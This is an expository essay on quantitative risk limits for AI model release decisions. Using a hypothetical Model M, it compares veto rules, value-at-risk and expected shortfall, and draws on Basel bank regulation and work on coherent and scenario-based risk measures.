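False alarms accumulate under the veto rule. Suppose a developer sets a limit of 3% on the rate at which a model completes some step of an attack, and requires the model to fail all of 100 independent trials. A model at the limit would pass this test slightly less than 5% of the time. But a model with a true rate of only 0.1% would still succeed at least once in about 10% of such tests, and the developer would wrongly block its release.

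With 20 independent tests, each with a 10% false-alarm rate, the chance that a safe model fails at least one is

1 − 0.9²⁰ ≈ 88%

A company that has to sell its models will not follow a rule for long if the rule blocks seven out of eight safe ones. Staff will learn to explain failures away or keep testing until the model passes, which will also weaken the protection against dangerous models.

A developer should not loosen the individual tests to make up for the low power of the combined one, that is, its tendency to miss true successes. *p-Hacking Inflates Type I Error Rates in the Error Statistical Approach* notes that researchers may do this. With two independent tests, for example, they could raise the error level of each from 5% to 22%, because 22% of 22% is about 5%. But this calculation assumes that the model is over both limits. A model over only one could pass 22% of the time, and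 a new model may well be dangerous in just one respect.

Running more trials is a better solution. If the developer used 210 trials and allowed up to two successes, a model at the 3% limit would still pass slightly less than 5% of the time. The false-alarm rate for the model at 0.1% would fall from about 10% to 0.13%, and 20 such tests would stop that model about 2.6% of the time. This works well for automated tests, where another hundred trials may cost little. It is much harder for uplift studies, which need people and laboratories, and it doesn't help with scenarios whose probability comes mainly from expert judgment.

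### What separate limits miss

Berger's result concerns whether a model meets each standard, not whether the standards together are strict enough. A buyer can judge fabric by its separate properties because fabric that barely meets all nine standards is still usable. But a model that barely passes every scenario could still be too dangerous to release, because the small chances of disaster add up across scenarios.

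Suppose a model has five independent catastrophic scenarios, each with a yearly probability of 0.8%, and the limit for each is 1%. The model passes even if the developer knows every probability exactly. But the chance of at least one catastrophe in the year is

1 − (1 − 0.008)⁵ ≈ 3.9%

If the developer had listed all five as one scenario called "catastrophic misuse", its probability would have been almost four times the limit. A developer can therefore turn a failure into a pass by dividing a scenario into smaller ones, without making the model any less dangerous.

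The highest-rating method has the same weakness. If assessors split Model M's biological attack into four rows, one per virus, each row might have a probability of 0.075%. Each would then have a risk level of 5 instead of 6 on Wisakanto and colleagues' table. This can happen without dishonesty, because a careful team will often list several specific attacks where a hurried team lists one vague threat. A developer can reduce the problem by setting limits for broad categories, such as all biological attacks, and fixing the categories before it sees any results. It still has to decide how many categories to use.

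Separate limits also don't account for how far a model is below them. Model M would get the same result if its developer halved all four probabilities. The rule would also stop a model with a 26% chance of fraud and no other dangers, whose expected loss would be only $0.26 billion, even though Model M passes with an expected loss of $6.2 billion.

The four limits do imply a ceiling on the total, whether or not the developer has calculated it. A model exactly at every limit would have an expected loss of $10.5 billion:

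0.25 × 1 + 0.025 × 50 + 0.005 × 1,000 + 0.002 × 2,000 = 10.5

Anyone who approves the separate limits has therefore accepted an expected loss of up to $10.5 billion a year. A developer should at least work out this figure and ask whether it would have approved that loss directly.

### Tightening the limits as scenarios are added

A defender of the veto rule can reply that the limits in these examples were simply too loose. If five scenarios at 0.8% are too dangerous together, the developer should lower the limit for each. The *union bound* shows how far. For any events A₁ to Aₖ,

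P(at least one happens) ≤ P(A₁) + P(A₂) + … + P(Aₖ)

The sum of the scenarios' probabilities can be higher than the chance of any catastrophe, because it counts a year with two catastrophes twice, but it can never be lower. The developer can therefore keep that chance below 1% by dividing 1% among the scenarios and keeping each one below its share. With equal shares, five scenarios would get 0.2% each, and 20 would get 0.05% each.

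The bound holds whether or not the scenarios are independent. If the five are independent, the limits are only slightly stricter than necessary, since the exact limit for each would be 0.201% instead of 0.2%. If they tend to happen together, the chance of at least one is further below the sum of their separate chances, so the limits are stricter than they need to be, although a year in which several happen would be much worse.

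This reply answers the five-scenario example. It also removes the advantage of splitting a scenario, because the scenario's share of the 1% must be split too. But small limits are hard to verify. Even when a developer can test a success rate directly, showing that it is below 0.05% takes about 6,000 trials without a success. No developer can estimate the probability of a biological attack that precisely.

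Dividing a fixed total also gives teams a reason to keep the list of scenarios short. If someone adds a sixth scenario, the limit for each of the first five falls from 0.2% to 0.17%, and a model that was about to pass may fail. The developer could reserve part of the 1% for later scenarios, so that adding one does not immediately lower the limits for the others.

Equal shares can also fail a model whose total is within the limit. A model with one scenario at 0.3% and four at 0.05% has a total of 0.5%, half of what the developer allows, but it fails because 0.3% exceeds the scenario's 0.2% share. The developer could give the first scenario a larger share in advance. But if it changes the shares after seeing the results, it is in effect applying a limit to the total, and it would be simpler to do so openly.

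Adding probabilities still leaves out the size of the losses. Model M's four probabilities add up to 22.4%, and fraud accounts for 20 percentage points of that. A developer trying to lower this sum would work on fraud and could leave the risk of a biological attack unchanged. Using expected loss corrects this, but it requires measuring all losses in a common unit, which the veto rule was meant to avoid.

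A developer can set a separate limit for each harm it refuses to trade against the others, and another limit for the total. If the limit on total expected loss were $5 billion, Model M would pass all four separate tests but fail the one on the total.

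## Combining losses into one figure, from value-at-risk to expected shortfall

Limiting the total loss requires a single figure for it. Expected loss is the simplest, but it doesn't show how the harm is spread over the years. A model that did exactly $6.2 billion of damage every year would have the same expected loss as Model M, which could cost more than $3 trillion in its worst year. Banks have the same difficulty with their trading losses, and their regulators have used two risk measures that describe bad years instead of average ones, first value-at-risk (VaR) and later expected shortfall (ES).

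### Two measures of a bad year

Let L be the loss over one year, and let α be a probability such as 99%. VaR is the smallest amount that the loss stays within with at least that probability:

VaR(α) = min{x : P(L ≤ x) ≥ α}

ES is the average of the VaRs at every level u from α up to 1:

ES(α) = 1/(1 − α) × ∫ VaR(u) du, from u = α to u = 1

If 1,000 equally likely years are ranked by loss, the 99% VaR is the largest loss outside the ten worst years, and the 99% ES is the average loss in those ten. If the losses in those ten years were larger, ES would rise but VaR would stay the same. Many finance papers call ES "conditional value-at-risk".

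VaR can suit a company's shareholders. If a loss of $60 billion would bankrupt a developer, its shareholders lose no more from a loss of $1,000 billion, so they may care only about the chance of exceeding $60 billion. The public bears the rest of the loss, so it also has reason to care how large the loss is.

### Four axioms

*Coherent Measures of Risk* (Artzner, Delbaen and colleagues, 1999) proposed four properties that a risk measure should have, and called a measure with all four "coherent". Here ρ(L) is the figure that a measure assigns to the loss L.

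*Monotonicity* requires that if L₁ is no larger than L₂ in every outcome, then ρ(L₁) ≤ ρ(L₂). For a release decision, this means that a safeguard that sometimes reduces the harm and never increases it cannot raise the model's risk figure. One plausible rule that breaks this axiom measures risk as the expected loss plus two standard deviations. Under this rule, a model that is certain to cause a $100 billion loss gets a figure of $100 billion. If a new safeguard prevents the loss half the time, the expected loss falls to $50 billion, but the standard deviation rises from zero to $50 billion, so the figure rises to $150 billion.

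*Translation invariance* requires that ρ(L + a) = ρ(L) + a for any fixed amount a. If a release were certain to cause another $1 billion of fraud, the figure would rise by exactly $1 billion. Banks need this property because they hold capital against losses, and each dollar they set aside should lower the remaining risk by a dollar. An AI developer has no reserve that could make up for an epidemic, so for a developer the axiom only ensures that the figure is in dollars and can be compared with a dollar limit.

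*Positive homogeneity* requires that ρ(hL) = hρ(L) for any h above zero. Doubling every loss doubles the figure, and converting the losses from dollars to euros can't change the decision. This is the most debatable axiom for catastrophes. A disaster ten times as large may be more than ten times as bad if it leaves too few people unharmed to help the rest recover. A developer who believes this can still use a coherent measure, but has to assign the larger disaster more than ten times the loss before applying the measure.

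*Subadditivity* requires that ρ(L₁ + L₂) ≤ ρ(L₁) + ρ(L₂), so the combined risk never exceeds the sum of the separate risks. If a biology team and a cybersecurity team each keep their risk within $100 billion, the company knows that the total risk is at most $200 billion, even if nobody has studied how the two risks are related.

The axioms rule out some measures but leave several. Expected loss satisfies all four, and so does the largest possible loss, which for Model M is $3,051 billion, the cost of a year in which all four disasters happen. *On the coherence of Expected Shortfall* (Acerbi and Tasche, 2002) proved that ES is coherent too. Any coherent measure can also be read as a worst case over a set of probability models, which is useful when experts disagree. VaR satisfies the other three axioms but fails subadditivity, so it is a poor guide to adding risks together. *Expected Shortfall*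 (Acerbi and Tasche, 2001) still goes too far in calling talk of non-coherent risk measures "as useless and dangerous as speaking of non-coherent measures of temperature", because VaR does show clearly how often losses pass a certain amount.

### Two deployments that look safe apart

Suppose a developer puts a model into two products. Each has a 0.8% chance of causing a $100 billion loss during the year, and the two are independent. Each product has a 99.2% chance of causing no loss, so its 99% VaR is zero. The chance that neither causes a loss is 0.992² ≈ 98.4%, which is below 99%, so the 99% VaR of the two together is $100 billion.

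For the 99% ES of one product, take the worst 1% of years. In 0.8% of years, the loss is $100 billion, and the remaining 0.2% have no loss, so the average is $80 billion. For both products, the worst 1% includes a 0.0064% chance that both cause a loss, for a total of $200 billion. The loss in the rest of those years is $100 billion:

(0.0064% × 200 + 0.9936% × 100) / 1% ≈ 101

| Billions of dollars | First product | Second product | Sum | Both together |
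|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% VaR | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| 99% ES | 80 | 80 | 160 | 101 |

A company that required each product to have a VaR below $50 billion would approve both, even though their combined VaR is $100 billion. A developer can exploit the veto rule in a similar way by splitting one scenario into several. The problem is more surprising with VaR because banks use it to combine risks.

VaR can even be lower than the expected loss. Each product has an expected loss of $0.8 billion and a VaR of zero, and the VaR would still be zero if the possible loss were a thousand times as large. By contrast, *Risk, utility and sensitivity to large losses* (2024) proves that ES at any level is higher than the expected loss, unless the loss is the same in every outcome.

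### Model M's worst years

Model M causes either no loss or only $1 billion of fraud in 97.6% of years. Adding the years with a cyberattack and nothing else brings the total to 99.2%. The 99% VaR is therefore $50 billion, the cost of one cyberattack.

The Basel Committee, which sets international standards for banks, uses ES at the 97.5% level, so the calculation for Model M covers the worst 2.5% of years. The table lists everything that happens in those years. Each contribution is the probability times the loss, divided by 2.5%. The losses in the first three rows include $1.2 billion for the average cost of any fraud or cyberattack in the same year.

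| What happens in the year | Probability | Loss (billions of dollars) | Contribution to ES (billions of dollars) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological attack and loss of control | 0.0003% | 3,001.2 | 0.4 |
| Loss of control, no biological attack | 0.0997% | 2,001.2 | 79.8 |
| Biological attack, no loss of control | 0.2997% | 1,001.2 | 120.0 |
| Cyberattack and fraud only | 0.3984% | 51 | 8.1 |
| Cyberattack only | 1.5936% | 50 | 31.9 |
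| Fraud only (part) | 0.1083% | 1 | 0.04 |
| Worst 2.5% of years | 2.5% | | 240.2 |

The 97.5% ES is about $240 billion, and years with a biological attack or loss of control account for $200 billion of it. If the loss from a biological attack doubled to $2,000 billion, ES would rise to about $360 billion. The 99% VaR would stay at $50 billion, even if the attack killed everyone on Earth. It does not depend on the size of these two disasters because their combined probability is only 0.4%, which is less than 1%.

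Because ES is subadditive, Model M's 97.5% ES can't be higher than the sum of the ES figures for its four scenarios, which is 241 (1 + 40 + 120 + 80). A higher figure would mean that one of the probabilities or losses in the model's table is wrong.

The last row of outcomes needs some care. Years with a cyberattack, a biological attack or loss of control make up only 2.39% of the total, so the calculation has to take the other 0.11% from the much larger group of years with fraud alone. Acerbi and Tasche's formula does this:

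ES(α) = [E(L × 1{L > VaR(α)}) + VaR(α) × (P(L ≤ VaR(α)) − α)] / (1 − α)

Here 1{…} equals 1 when the condition holds and 0 otherwise. The first term covers every loss above VaR, and the second adds just enough years at VaR itself to make up the full 2.5%. Averaging all losses at or above the 97.5% VaR, which is $1 billion for Model M, would instead include every year with fraud and give $28 billion. Averaging only the losses strictly above VaR would give $251 billion. Acerbi and Tasche point out that the different definitions agree when losses vary continuously, as they roughly do in large markets. They give different answers when losses jump from one fixed amount to another, as they do in a short list of threat scenarios, and averaging all losses at or above VaR can then break subadditivity.

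For a model like this one, ES adds little to the expected loss. If the chance of any loss is below 2.5%, the worst 2.5% of years contain every loss, and the 97.5% ES is the expected loss divided by 0.025, or 40 times as much. Model M comes close to this. Forty times its expected loss is $248 billion, which is $8 billion more than its ES, and the difference comes from years with fraud alone. A developer that replaced a $5 billion limit on expected loss with a $200 billion limit on ES would therefore make nearly the same decisions about models like Model M.

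Expected loss rises much more than ES when common harms grow. If each year of fraud cost $10 billion instead of $1 billion, the expected loss would rise by 29%, from $6.2 billion to $8 billion, while ES would rise by less than 1%, to $242 billion. ES helps keep frequent, moderate harms from dominating a decision about catastrophes, but a developer that used it alone would barely notice the extra fraud.

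ES also depends heavily on the level. Model M's ES is $240 billion at 97.5%, $531 billion at 99% and $2,004 billion at 99.9%. The worst 0.1% of years are exactly those with loss of control, so at 99.9% a biological attack adds to ES only if it happens in the same year as a loss of control. By choosing the level, the developer decides which disasters affect the figure, so it should choose before it has any results.

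### Why bank regulators replaced VaR

In 1996, the Basel Committee added trading losses to its capital rules and allowed banks to calculate these losses with their own models, using value-at-risk at 99% over ten days. Banks then went into the 2008 crisis with far too little capital to cover their trading losses.

The Basel Committee's *Fundamental review of the trading book* (2013) confirmed a 2012 proposal to replace VaR with ES. Its main criticism was that VaR could not capture "tail risk", the size of losses in the rare cases beyond the chosen level. It also found that the old VaR rule had given banks an incentive to take on such risk. A trader could sell insurance against an event with a 0.8% chance of happening and collect the premiums, and the trade's 99% VaR would not include the possible payout.

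The Committee chose 97.5% because it expected ES at that level to reflect a "broadly similar" amount of risk to VaR at 99%. The match is very close for a normal distribution, the bell curve. With an average loss of zero and a standard deviation of σ, the two figures are

99% VaR = 2.33σ

97.5% ES = φ(1.96)/0.025 × σ ≈ 2.34σ

where φ is the height of the standard bell curve. A bank whose losses followed that curve would need almost the same capital as before, and a bank with more extreme losses would need more. Model M is nothing like a bell curve. Its 97.5% ES is almost five times its 99% VaR, so a developer that adopted Basel's level could not assume that its old limit for VaR would still make sense.

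The Committee also expected ES to be generally more stable than VaR and often less sensitive to extreme outliers. The stability claim is plausible for banks because, with 250 trading days of data, a 99% VaR depends mostly on the second- or third-worst day, while a 97.5% ES averages about the six worst days.

Banks had fitted their models to calm markets, so besides changing the formula, the Committee told them to calculate ES for the most severe 12 months in a record going back at least to 2005. Most banks lack data that far back for some of what they trade, so they calculate the stressed ES with a smaller set of prices and interest rates, then scale it up by the ratio of the full figure to the reduced figure for the latest year. If the reduced set gave $300 million under stress, and the latest figures were $120 million for the full set and $100 million for the reduced one, the stressed ES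 would be 300 × 120/100 = $360 million. The Committee also limited how much banks could lower the total by assuming that their risks offset one another.

The Committee published the final standard in January 2016 and expected national supervisors to implement it by January 2019, according to *Revised market risk framework* (2017), a summary from the Bank for International Settlements, which hosts the Committee. Almost eight years after that date, the change is still incomplete in the largest Western markets.

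In the European Union, the rules are due to apply from January 1, 2027, after two postponements. But in June 2026, the European Commission adopted a measure that removes most of their effect. Reuters' *EU delays bank risk capital framework by three years, awaiting US, standards* (2026) describes the measure as a three-year delay and reports that EU governments and the European Parliament had six months to veto it. More precisely, according to AFME (2026), a trade group for financial firms, banks will start using the new rules in January, but a multiplier will offset any resulting rise in their capital requirements until the end of 2029. *EBA could release FRTB recommendations before year-end* (Wilkes, 2026) reports that the European Banking Authority may recommend further changes before the end of this year.

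Britain will apply most of the latest Basel standards from January 1, 2027, but the rules for banks' own trading-risk models will follow a year later, according to HM Treasury. Regulation Tomorrow's *Implementation of Basel 3.1* (2026) explains that banks can keep using their already approved models until then. In the United States, the Federal Reserve's *Fact Sheet on Proposals* (2026), published in March, describes a proposal to replace the VaR-based measure with one based on ES. Regulators took comments until June 18.

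These delays are weak evidence for or against ES. The Commission wanted to avoid putting European banks at a disadvantage to American and British ones, and Britain was also waiting to see what other countries would do. Even where the new rules apply, some banks avoid building ES models. *Already under FRTB, some banks hope for modelling reprieve* (Wood, 2026) reports that the Bank of Montreal and UBS chose the standardized method, in which regulators supply the formula. The Committee used ES to set the numbers in that method too, so ES still affects these banks indirectly.

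### Scoring a forecast

The best-known technical objection to ES is that forecasts of it are hard to compare with what later happens. Statisticians call a measure *elicitable* if some scoring rule gives forecasters the best expected score for reporting its true value. For the average, squared error works. For VaR, *On the Measurement of Economic Tail Risk* (2014) gives a rule that scores a forecast x against an actual loss y:

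S(x, y) = (1{x ≥ y} − α)(x − y)

Lower scores are better. At the 99% level, a forecast that is $1 billion too high adds 0.01 points to the score, and one that is $1 billion too low adds 0.99. A forecaster minimizes the expected score by naming the amount that losses exceed 1% of the time, which is the VaR.

Gneiting proved in 2011 that ES has no such rule. *What is the best risk measure in practice?* (2013) explains that if two loss distributions have the same figure under an elicitable measure, any mixture of them must have that figure too. ES does not meet this condition. Suppose one model is certain to cause a loss of $80 billion, and another has a 0.8% chance of causing a loss of $100 billion. Both have a 99% ES of $80 billion. If a coin toss decides which one the developer releases, the worst 1% of outcomes consists of a 0.4% chance of losing $100 billion and a 0.6% chance of losing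 $80 billion, so the ES is $88 billion.

No scoring rule can make the right answer the best forecast in all three cases. The right answer is 80 for each model and 88 for the coin toss. But a rule that makes 80 the best forecast for each model also makes it the best forecast for the coin toss, because the expected score for the toss is the average of the expected scores for the two models.

According to *Mooted VAR substitute cannot be back-tested, says top quant*, the mathematician Paul Embrechts urged the Basel Committee to keep VaR rather than replace it with ES, because banks could not properly backtest ES, which means checking past forecasts against actual losses.

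Later work has weakened the objection. Fissler and Ziegel proved in 2016 that VaR and ES are elicitable as a pair, so a rule can score a forecaster who reports both. Fissler, Ziegel and Gneiting (2015), in *Expected Shortfall is jointly elicitable with Value at Risk*, used the result to build a test for comparing two forecasting methods. They also accepted that elicitability is irrelevant to the traditional backtest, which checks only whether one model's forecasts are right. *Multinomial VaR Backtests* (2016) uses a simpler, indirect test of ES that checks VaR at several levels, since ES is an average of VaRs. Bank regulators planned from the start to keep VaR for backtesting. This makes some sense because counting how often losses exceed a VaR forecast is easy and a bank gets a new result every trading day, though *In-depth introduction*, a Risk.net explainer, says the plan looked odd to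 some people.

Using an *expectile*, a generalization of the average, avoids the problem entirely. *Coherence and elicitability* (2013) notes that expectiles are the only measures that are coherent, elicitable and dependent solely on the distribution of losses. Model M's 99% expectile is $357 billion, which means that the average excess of losses above that amount is one ninety-ninth of the average gap below it. Few executives could judge from that definition whether $357 billion is acceptable, but most can understand the average loss in the worst 2.5% of years. The ordinary expected loss is also an expectile, and a simple one, so a developer that cares most about scoring forecasts can use it.

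Elicitability matters least for disasters that have no record. A developer would expect losses to exceed a correct 99% yearly VaR about once a century. If the true chance were 3% a year instead of 1%, the developer would still have a 74% chance of seeing no such loss in ten years. It therefore could not usefully backtest either VaR or expected shortfall for biological attacks or loss of control. VaR loses its advantage for these risks, where the developer would most want it.

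### Losses without an upper limit

ES exists only if the average loss is finite, a condition that Acerbi and Tasche state in their definition. Some very heavy-tailed distributions make huge losses likely enough that the average is infinite. Suppose the chance of losing more than x billion dollars in a year is 1/x, for any x above 1. This gives a 2% chance of losing more than $50 billion and a 0.1% chance of losing more than $1,000 billion, which is not very different from Model M. The 99% VaR is $100 billion, but both the expected loss and ES are infinite.

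The world doesn't have an infinite amount to lose, so one reply is to cap the loss. If the cap is C billion dollars, the 97.5% ES becomes

40 × [1 + ln(C/40)]

With a cap of $10,000 billion, expected shortfall is $261 billion. With a cap of $100,000 billion, roughly the world's yearly output, it is $353 billion. Each further tenfold increase in the cap adds $92 billion. A cap makes expected shortfall finite, but the result then depends on the cap, which nobody can estimate from past disasters.

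Model M avoids this difficulty only because its table gives each scenario one fixed loss and leaves out extinction. Including extinction at the earlier price of $80,000 trillion would add $3,200 trillion to the 97.5% ES. VaR would remain at $50 billion, which is a usable number but far understates the danger. Neither figure helps much, so extinction still needs its own limit.

### Sensitivity to extreme estimates

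The most serious objection for AI developers is about robustness, meaning how much a small change in the data can alter the result. Cont, Deguest and Scandolo showed in 2010 that subadditivity and robustness conflict for a broad class of measures that includes ES, as *Coherence and elicitability* recounts. Kou, Peng and Heyde raised related concerns in 2013. If a bank has 1,000 days of data, its 97.5% ES is the average of the 25 worst daily losses. Adding $1 billion to the single worst loss raises the ES by $40 million, while the 99% VaR does not change. This qualifies the Basel Committee's claim about outliers, because averaging more days smooths out ordinary variation but cannot remove the effect of one enormous loss.

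For an AI developer, the outlier is more likely to be one expert's opinion. Suppose five experts estimate the loss from a biological attack. Four say $1,000 billion and the fifth says $10,000 billion, so their average is $2,800 billion. The fifth estimate raises Model M's ES from $240 billion to $456 billion, which could change the decision.

VaR would stay at $50 billion, but it would also stay there if all five experts said $10,000 billion. Ignoring an extreme estimate is sensible when it is probably a mistake, but with catastrophes it may be the only estimate that is right, so a measure that can never respond to it is a poor safeguard.

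VaR is not always robust either. If the estimated probability of a biological attack rises from 0.90% to 0.91%, Model M's 99% VaR jumps from $51 billion to $1,000 billion, because the chance of a biological attack or loss of control has just passed 1%. ES rises only from $471 billion to $474 billion.

Such jumps are especially troublesome when a developer tries to lower the figure. *Robustness in the Optimization of Risk Measures* (Embrechts, Schied and Wang, 2018) studied choosing the action with the lowest measured risk, and found that in many simple problems the choice is generally not robust when risk is measured by VaR, but is when it is measured by ES. Embrechts had wanted Basel to keep VaR, but this result is one of the better arguments for replacing it.

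Suppose the developer of Model M improves its safeguards until the chance of a cyberattack falls from 2% to 0.6%. The 99% VaR then drops from $50 billion to $1 billion, which is less than the expected loss of $5.5 billion. A developer judged by VaR would have good reason to stop there, without reducing the two largest dangers. But if the true chance of a cyberattack were 0.7%, VaR would be $50 billion again. ES would be $213 billion at 0.6% and $215 billion at 0.7%, so a developer judged by ES would gain little by aiming for exactly 0.6%.

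ES is therefore the better of the two for a release decision, though its sensitivity to guesses remains a problem. A developer can limit this problem by showing how the figure changes with each doubtful estimate. For the biological attack, the earlier range of 0.1% to 1% gives Model M an ES of $160 billion to $509 billion. With a limit of $300 billion, the developer would release the model if it believed the most optimistic expert, but not the most pessimistic.

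## Deciding when experts disagree about the probabilities

The two extreme ES figures for Model M, $160 billion and $509 billion, differ because of one disputed number, the chance of a biological attack within the year. Disagreement on this scale is normal. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 biosecurity experts, virologists and superforecasters (people with a record of accurate forecasts) for the probability of a human-caused outbreak in 2028 that kills at least 100,000 people or does $1 trillion in damage. The median answer was 0.3%, the lower quartile was 0.005%, and the upper quartile was 1%, 200 times the lower quartile. The question included laboratory accidents and was not about any particular AI model, so a developer could not copy the answers directly into its own table.

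Suppose Model M's developer consults three groups of experts, who put the probability of the biological attack at 0.1%, 0.3% and 1% and agree about everything else. Each group has its own *probability model*, a complete set of probabilities for all four threat scenarios. Many finance papers call a probability model a "scenario", and by "worst scenario" they mean the set of probabilities that gives the highest risk figure. For Model M, that is the set with the 1% estimate, not the worst disaster, which would be loss of control.

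### Every coherent measure is a worst case

The 1999 paper in which Artzner and colleagues defined coherence also contains a theorem about sets of probability models. If there are finitely many possible outcomes, a risk measure ρ satisfies the four axioms exactly when some set 𝒬 of probability models exists such that, for every loss L,

ρ(L) = max E_Q(L), over all Q in 𝒬

where E_Q(L) is the expected loss under model Q. Model M has 16 possible outcomes, since each of its four disasters either happens or does not. With infinitely many outcomes, the theorem needs an extra continuity condition.

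A maximum of this kind is subadditive. Under the model that gives L₁ + L₂ its highest expected value, the expected sum is the expected value of L₁ plus that of L₂, and neither can be higher than its own maximum over the set. The converse, that every coherent measure is the maximum expected value over some set of models, is harder to prove and relies on the geometry of convex sets.

The set contains one probability model for the ordinary expected loss and every model for the largest possible loss. For the 97.5% ES, it contains every model that multiplies the developer's probability of each outcome by at most 40. For Model M, the worst of these puts all the probability on the worst 2.5% of years, which raises the chance of a cyberattack to 80%, a biological attack to 12% and loss of control to 4%. The expected loss under that model is $240 billion, the same as the ES. A developer that uses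 ES is therefore already basing its decision on a much more pessimistic model than its own, even if all its experts agree.

By the theorem, a risk limit can also be read as a test that a position must pass under every probability model in the set. Artzner, Delbaen and colleagues (2002), in *Coherent Multiperiod Risk Measurement*, call these models "test probabilities". With a coherent measure and a limit of $300 billion, the developer releases the AI model only if its expected loss is at most $300 billion under every probability model in the set. This is again a veto rule, except that release is blocked by a failure under any one probability model instead of in any one threat scenario.

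### How an exchange used the idea

Artzner and colleagues gave the example of SPAN in 1999. SPAN was the Chicago Mercantile Exchange's system for setting margins, the deposits that traders leave with the exchange to cover possible losses. It calculated what a trader's holdings would lose in 16 situations. In 14 of them, the price of a futures contract stayed the same or moved up or down by a third, two thirds or all of a set range, while its volatility rose or fell. The other two were extreme price moves, for which SPAN counted only 35% of the loss. The margin was the largest of the 16 results.

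Suppose a trader would lose at most $6 million in the 14 ordinary situations, but $20 million in one of the extreme ones. Since 35% of $20 million is $7 million, which is more than $6 million, the margin is $7 million.

Artzner and colleagues showed that SPAN fits their theorem, even though it appears to list events without probabilities. Each ordinary situation is a probability model in which that situation is certain. Each extreme one is a model with a 35% chance of the extreme move and a 65% chance that prices do not move. The margin is then the largest expected loss over 16 probability models, so SPAN is coherent. The 35% only determined how much the extreme moves counted, and nobody at the exchange had to believe it was the actual chance of an extreme move.

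### Max-ES and the three groups

The simplest way to apply this to experts is to calculate ES under each group's model and take the highest figure. Wang and Ziegel (2021), in *Scenario-based Risk Evaluation*, call this measure Max-ES:

Max-ES(α) = max ES_Q(α), over all Q in 𝒬

The alternatives are to average the groups' ES figures, which Wang and Ziegel call Average-ES, or to average their probabilities and calculate one ES from the result. For the biological attack, the average of the three probabilities is about 0.47%.

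| Method | 97.5% ES (billions of dollars) | Within a limit of 300? |
|---|---|---|
| Group at 0.1% | 160 | Yes |
| Group at 0.3% (also the median) | 240 | Yes |
| Group at 1% | 509 | No |
| Average of the three ES figures | 303 | No |
| ES under the averaged probabilities | 306 | No |
| Max-ES | 509 | No |

The two averages differ by about $3 billion because they include different years. Averaging the three ES figures uses the worst 2.5% of years from each group. The two more optimistic groups don't expect enough serious disasters to fill their 2.5%, so their figures include some years with only fraud, while the pessimistic group's figure leaves out some years with a cyberattack. Averaging the probabilities first pools all the years, so the omitted cyberattack years replace the fraud years.

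Fadina, Liu and Wang (2021) prove in *A Framework for Measures of Risk under Uncertainty* that ES under averaged probabilities is never lower than the average of the individual ES figures. VaR can be lower. Model M's 99% VaR is $50 billion for each of the two optimistic groups and $1,000 billion for the pessimistic one, an average of $367 billion. But under the averaged probabilities, the chance of a biological attack or loss of control is below 1%, so VaR is $50 billion, the same as if the pessimistic group had been left out. Fadina and colleagues also show that a risk measure that never falls below the average in this way, and meets a few other conditions, must be subadditive. They consider this a new argument for ES over VaR.

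If a developer estimates these figures by simulation, the maximum will tend to be too high, because the model with the highest estimate is often one whose estimate was pushed up by random error. If three models each had a true ES of $300 billion, and each estimate had an independent standard error of $20 billion, the largest estimate would average about $317 billion. *Simulation of Coherent Risk Measures Based on Generalized Scenarios* proposes ways to put a confidence interval of fixed width around such a maximum.

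### What the axioms establish

Wang and Ziegel require a risk measure to give two losses the same figure if the losses have the same distribution under every model in the set. Among such measures, any weighted average of ES figures is coherent, and so is the maximum of several such averages. A developer could therefore take the simple average of Max-ES and Average-ES, which is $406 billion for Model M, and still have a coherent measure.

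They also prove that no other coherent measures of this kind exist, but the proof applies only when the models are *mutually singular* and a further technical condition holds. Models are mutually singular when each gives all of its probability to outcomes that have zero probability under the others. Models for different states of the economy can be mutually singular, because a year cannot be both a boom and a slump. The three groups of experts consider all the same outcomes possible, so their models are not mutually singular, and the theorem does not show that Model M's developer has to use maximums and averages.

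Some of the measures that this allows are strange. Wang and Ziegel give the example of twice the expected loss under one model minus the expected loss under another. Doubling the middle group's expected loss and subtracting the optimists' gives 2 × 6.2 − 4.2 = 8.2 billion dollars. This is coherent because it equals the expected loss with a 0.5% chance of a biological attack, but the figure would fall if the optimists became more worried. Subtracting the pessimists' expected loss instead gives 2 × 6.2 − 13.2 = −0.8 billion dollars, a negative risk for an AI model that can only do harm. Maximums of weighted averages of ES avoid this problem because they are coherent for every set of models.

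Fadina and colleagues treat the set of probability models as an input, like the loss, so they can ask how the figure should change when the set does. This suits a company that controls both inputs. If Model M's figure fell from $509 billion to $240 billion, the developer might have improved its safeguards or stopped consulting the pessimistic experts.

Two of their axioms together imply the worst-case rule, under which the overall figure equals the highest figure from any single model. One is *uncertainty aversion*, which requires that adding a model to the set never lowers the figure. The other requires that the overall figure never exceeds the highest figure from any single model. By uncertainty aversion, the overall figure is at least as high as the figure for each model in the set, and so at least as high as the highest of them. By the other axiom it is no higher, so the two are equal.

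Almost everyone would accept the upper limit, so the argument depends on uncertainty aversion. Fadina and colleagues doubt that uncertainty aversion is always desirable, since a new probability model that makes a loss look safe might be a good reason to lower the estimate. If a fourth group of experts studied Model M and also arrived at 0.1%, most people would become a little less worried. Average-ES would fall from $303 billion to $267 billion, while Max-ES would stay at $509 billion.

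That example also shows an advantage of uncertainty aversion. The fourth group brought the average below the $300 billion limit, and a developer that wanted to release Model M could have sought out such a group. Under Max-ES, adding reassuring experts cannot offset one expert's worrying estimate.

### Testing the worst-case rule

Share prices provide some evidence that the worst case protects against a wrong model. Wang and Ziegel calculated the daily 97.5% expected shortfall (ES) for two portfolios, one of Apple and Walmart shares and one of BMW and Siemens shares, using the previous year of prices. They compared it with Max-ES, the highest ES for any one-year period in the previous ten years, which imitates the Basel Committee's rule about the most severe 12 months. The ordinary ES ranged from about 2% to 9% of a portfolio's value. It was low just before the 2007 financial crisis and then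 rose sharply, so a bank that relied on it would have entered the crisis with too little capital. Max-ES stayed between about 6% and 9% and rose only moderately in the crisis.

Max-ES is at least as high as the true ES if one of the models in the set is right, but a mixture of the models can have a higher ES than any of them. In the earlier coin-toss example, the two models each had an ES of $80 billion, and their mixture had an ES of $88 billion. If the truth may lie between the experts' views, the developer should add the mixtures to the set. This doesn't change max-ES for Model M, because the pessimists' ES is higher than that of any mixture.

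A more practical problem is that the most pessimistic expert alone decides the outcome. If a fourth group put the chance of a biological attack at 5%, Max-ES would double to just over $1,000 billion, however many other groups gave lower estimates. Adding experts can raise the maximum but never lower it, so a developer that consults widely will find it harder to release its model than one that consults only a few.

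The answer therefore depends on whose probabilities are included in the set. In Wang and Ziegel's data, Max-ES for the American shares was high until about 1998 because of one day, the stock market crash of October 19, 1987. It then fell because the crash dropped out of the ten-year window, although another crash was no less possible.

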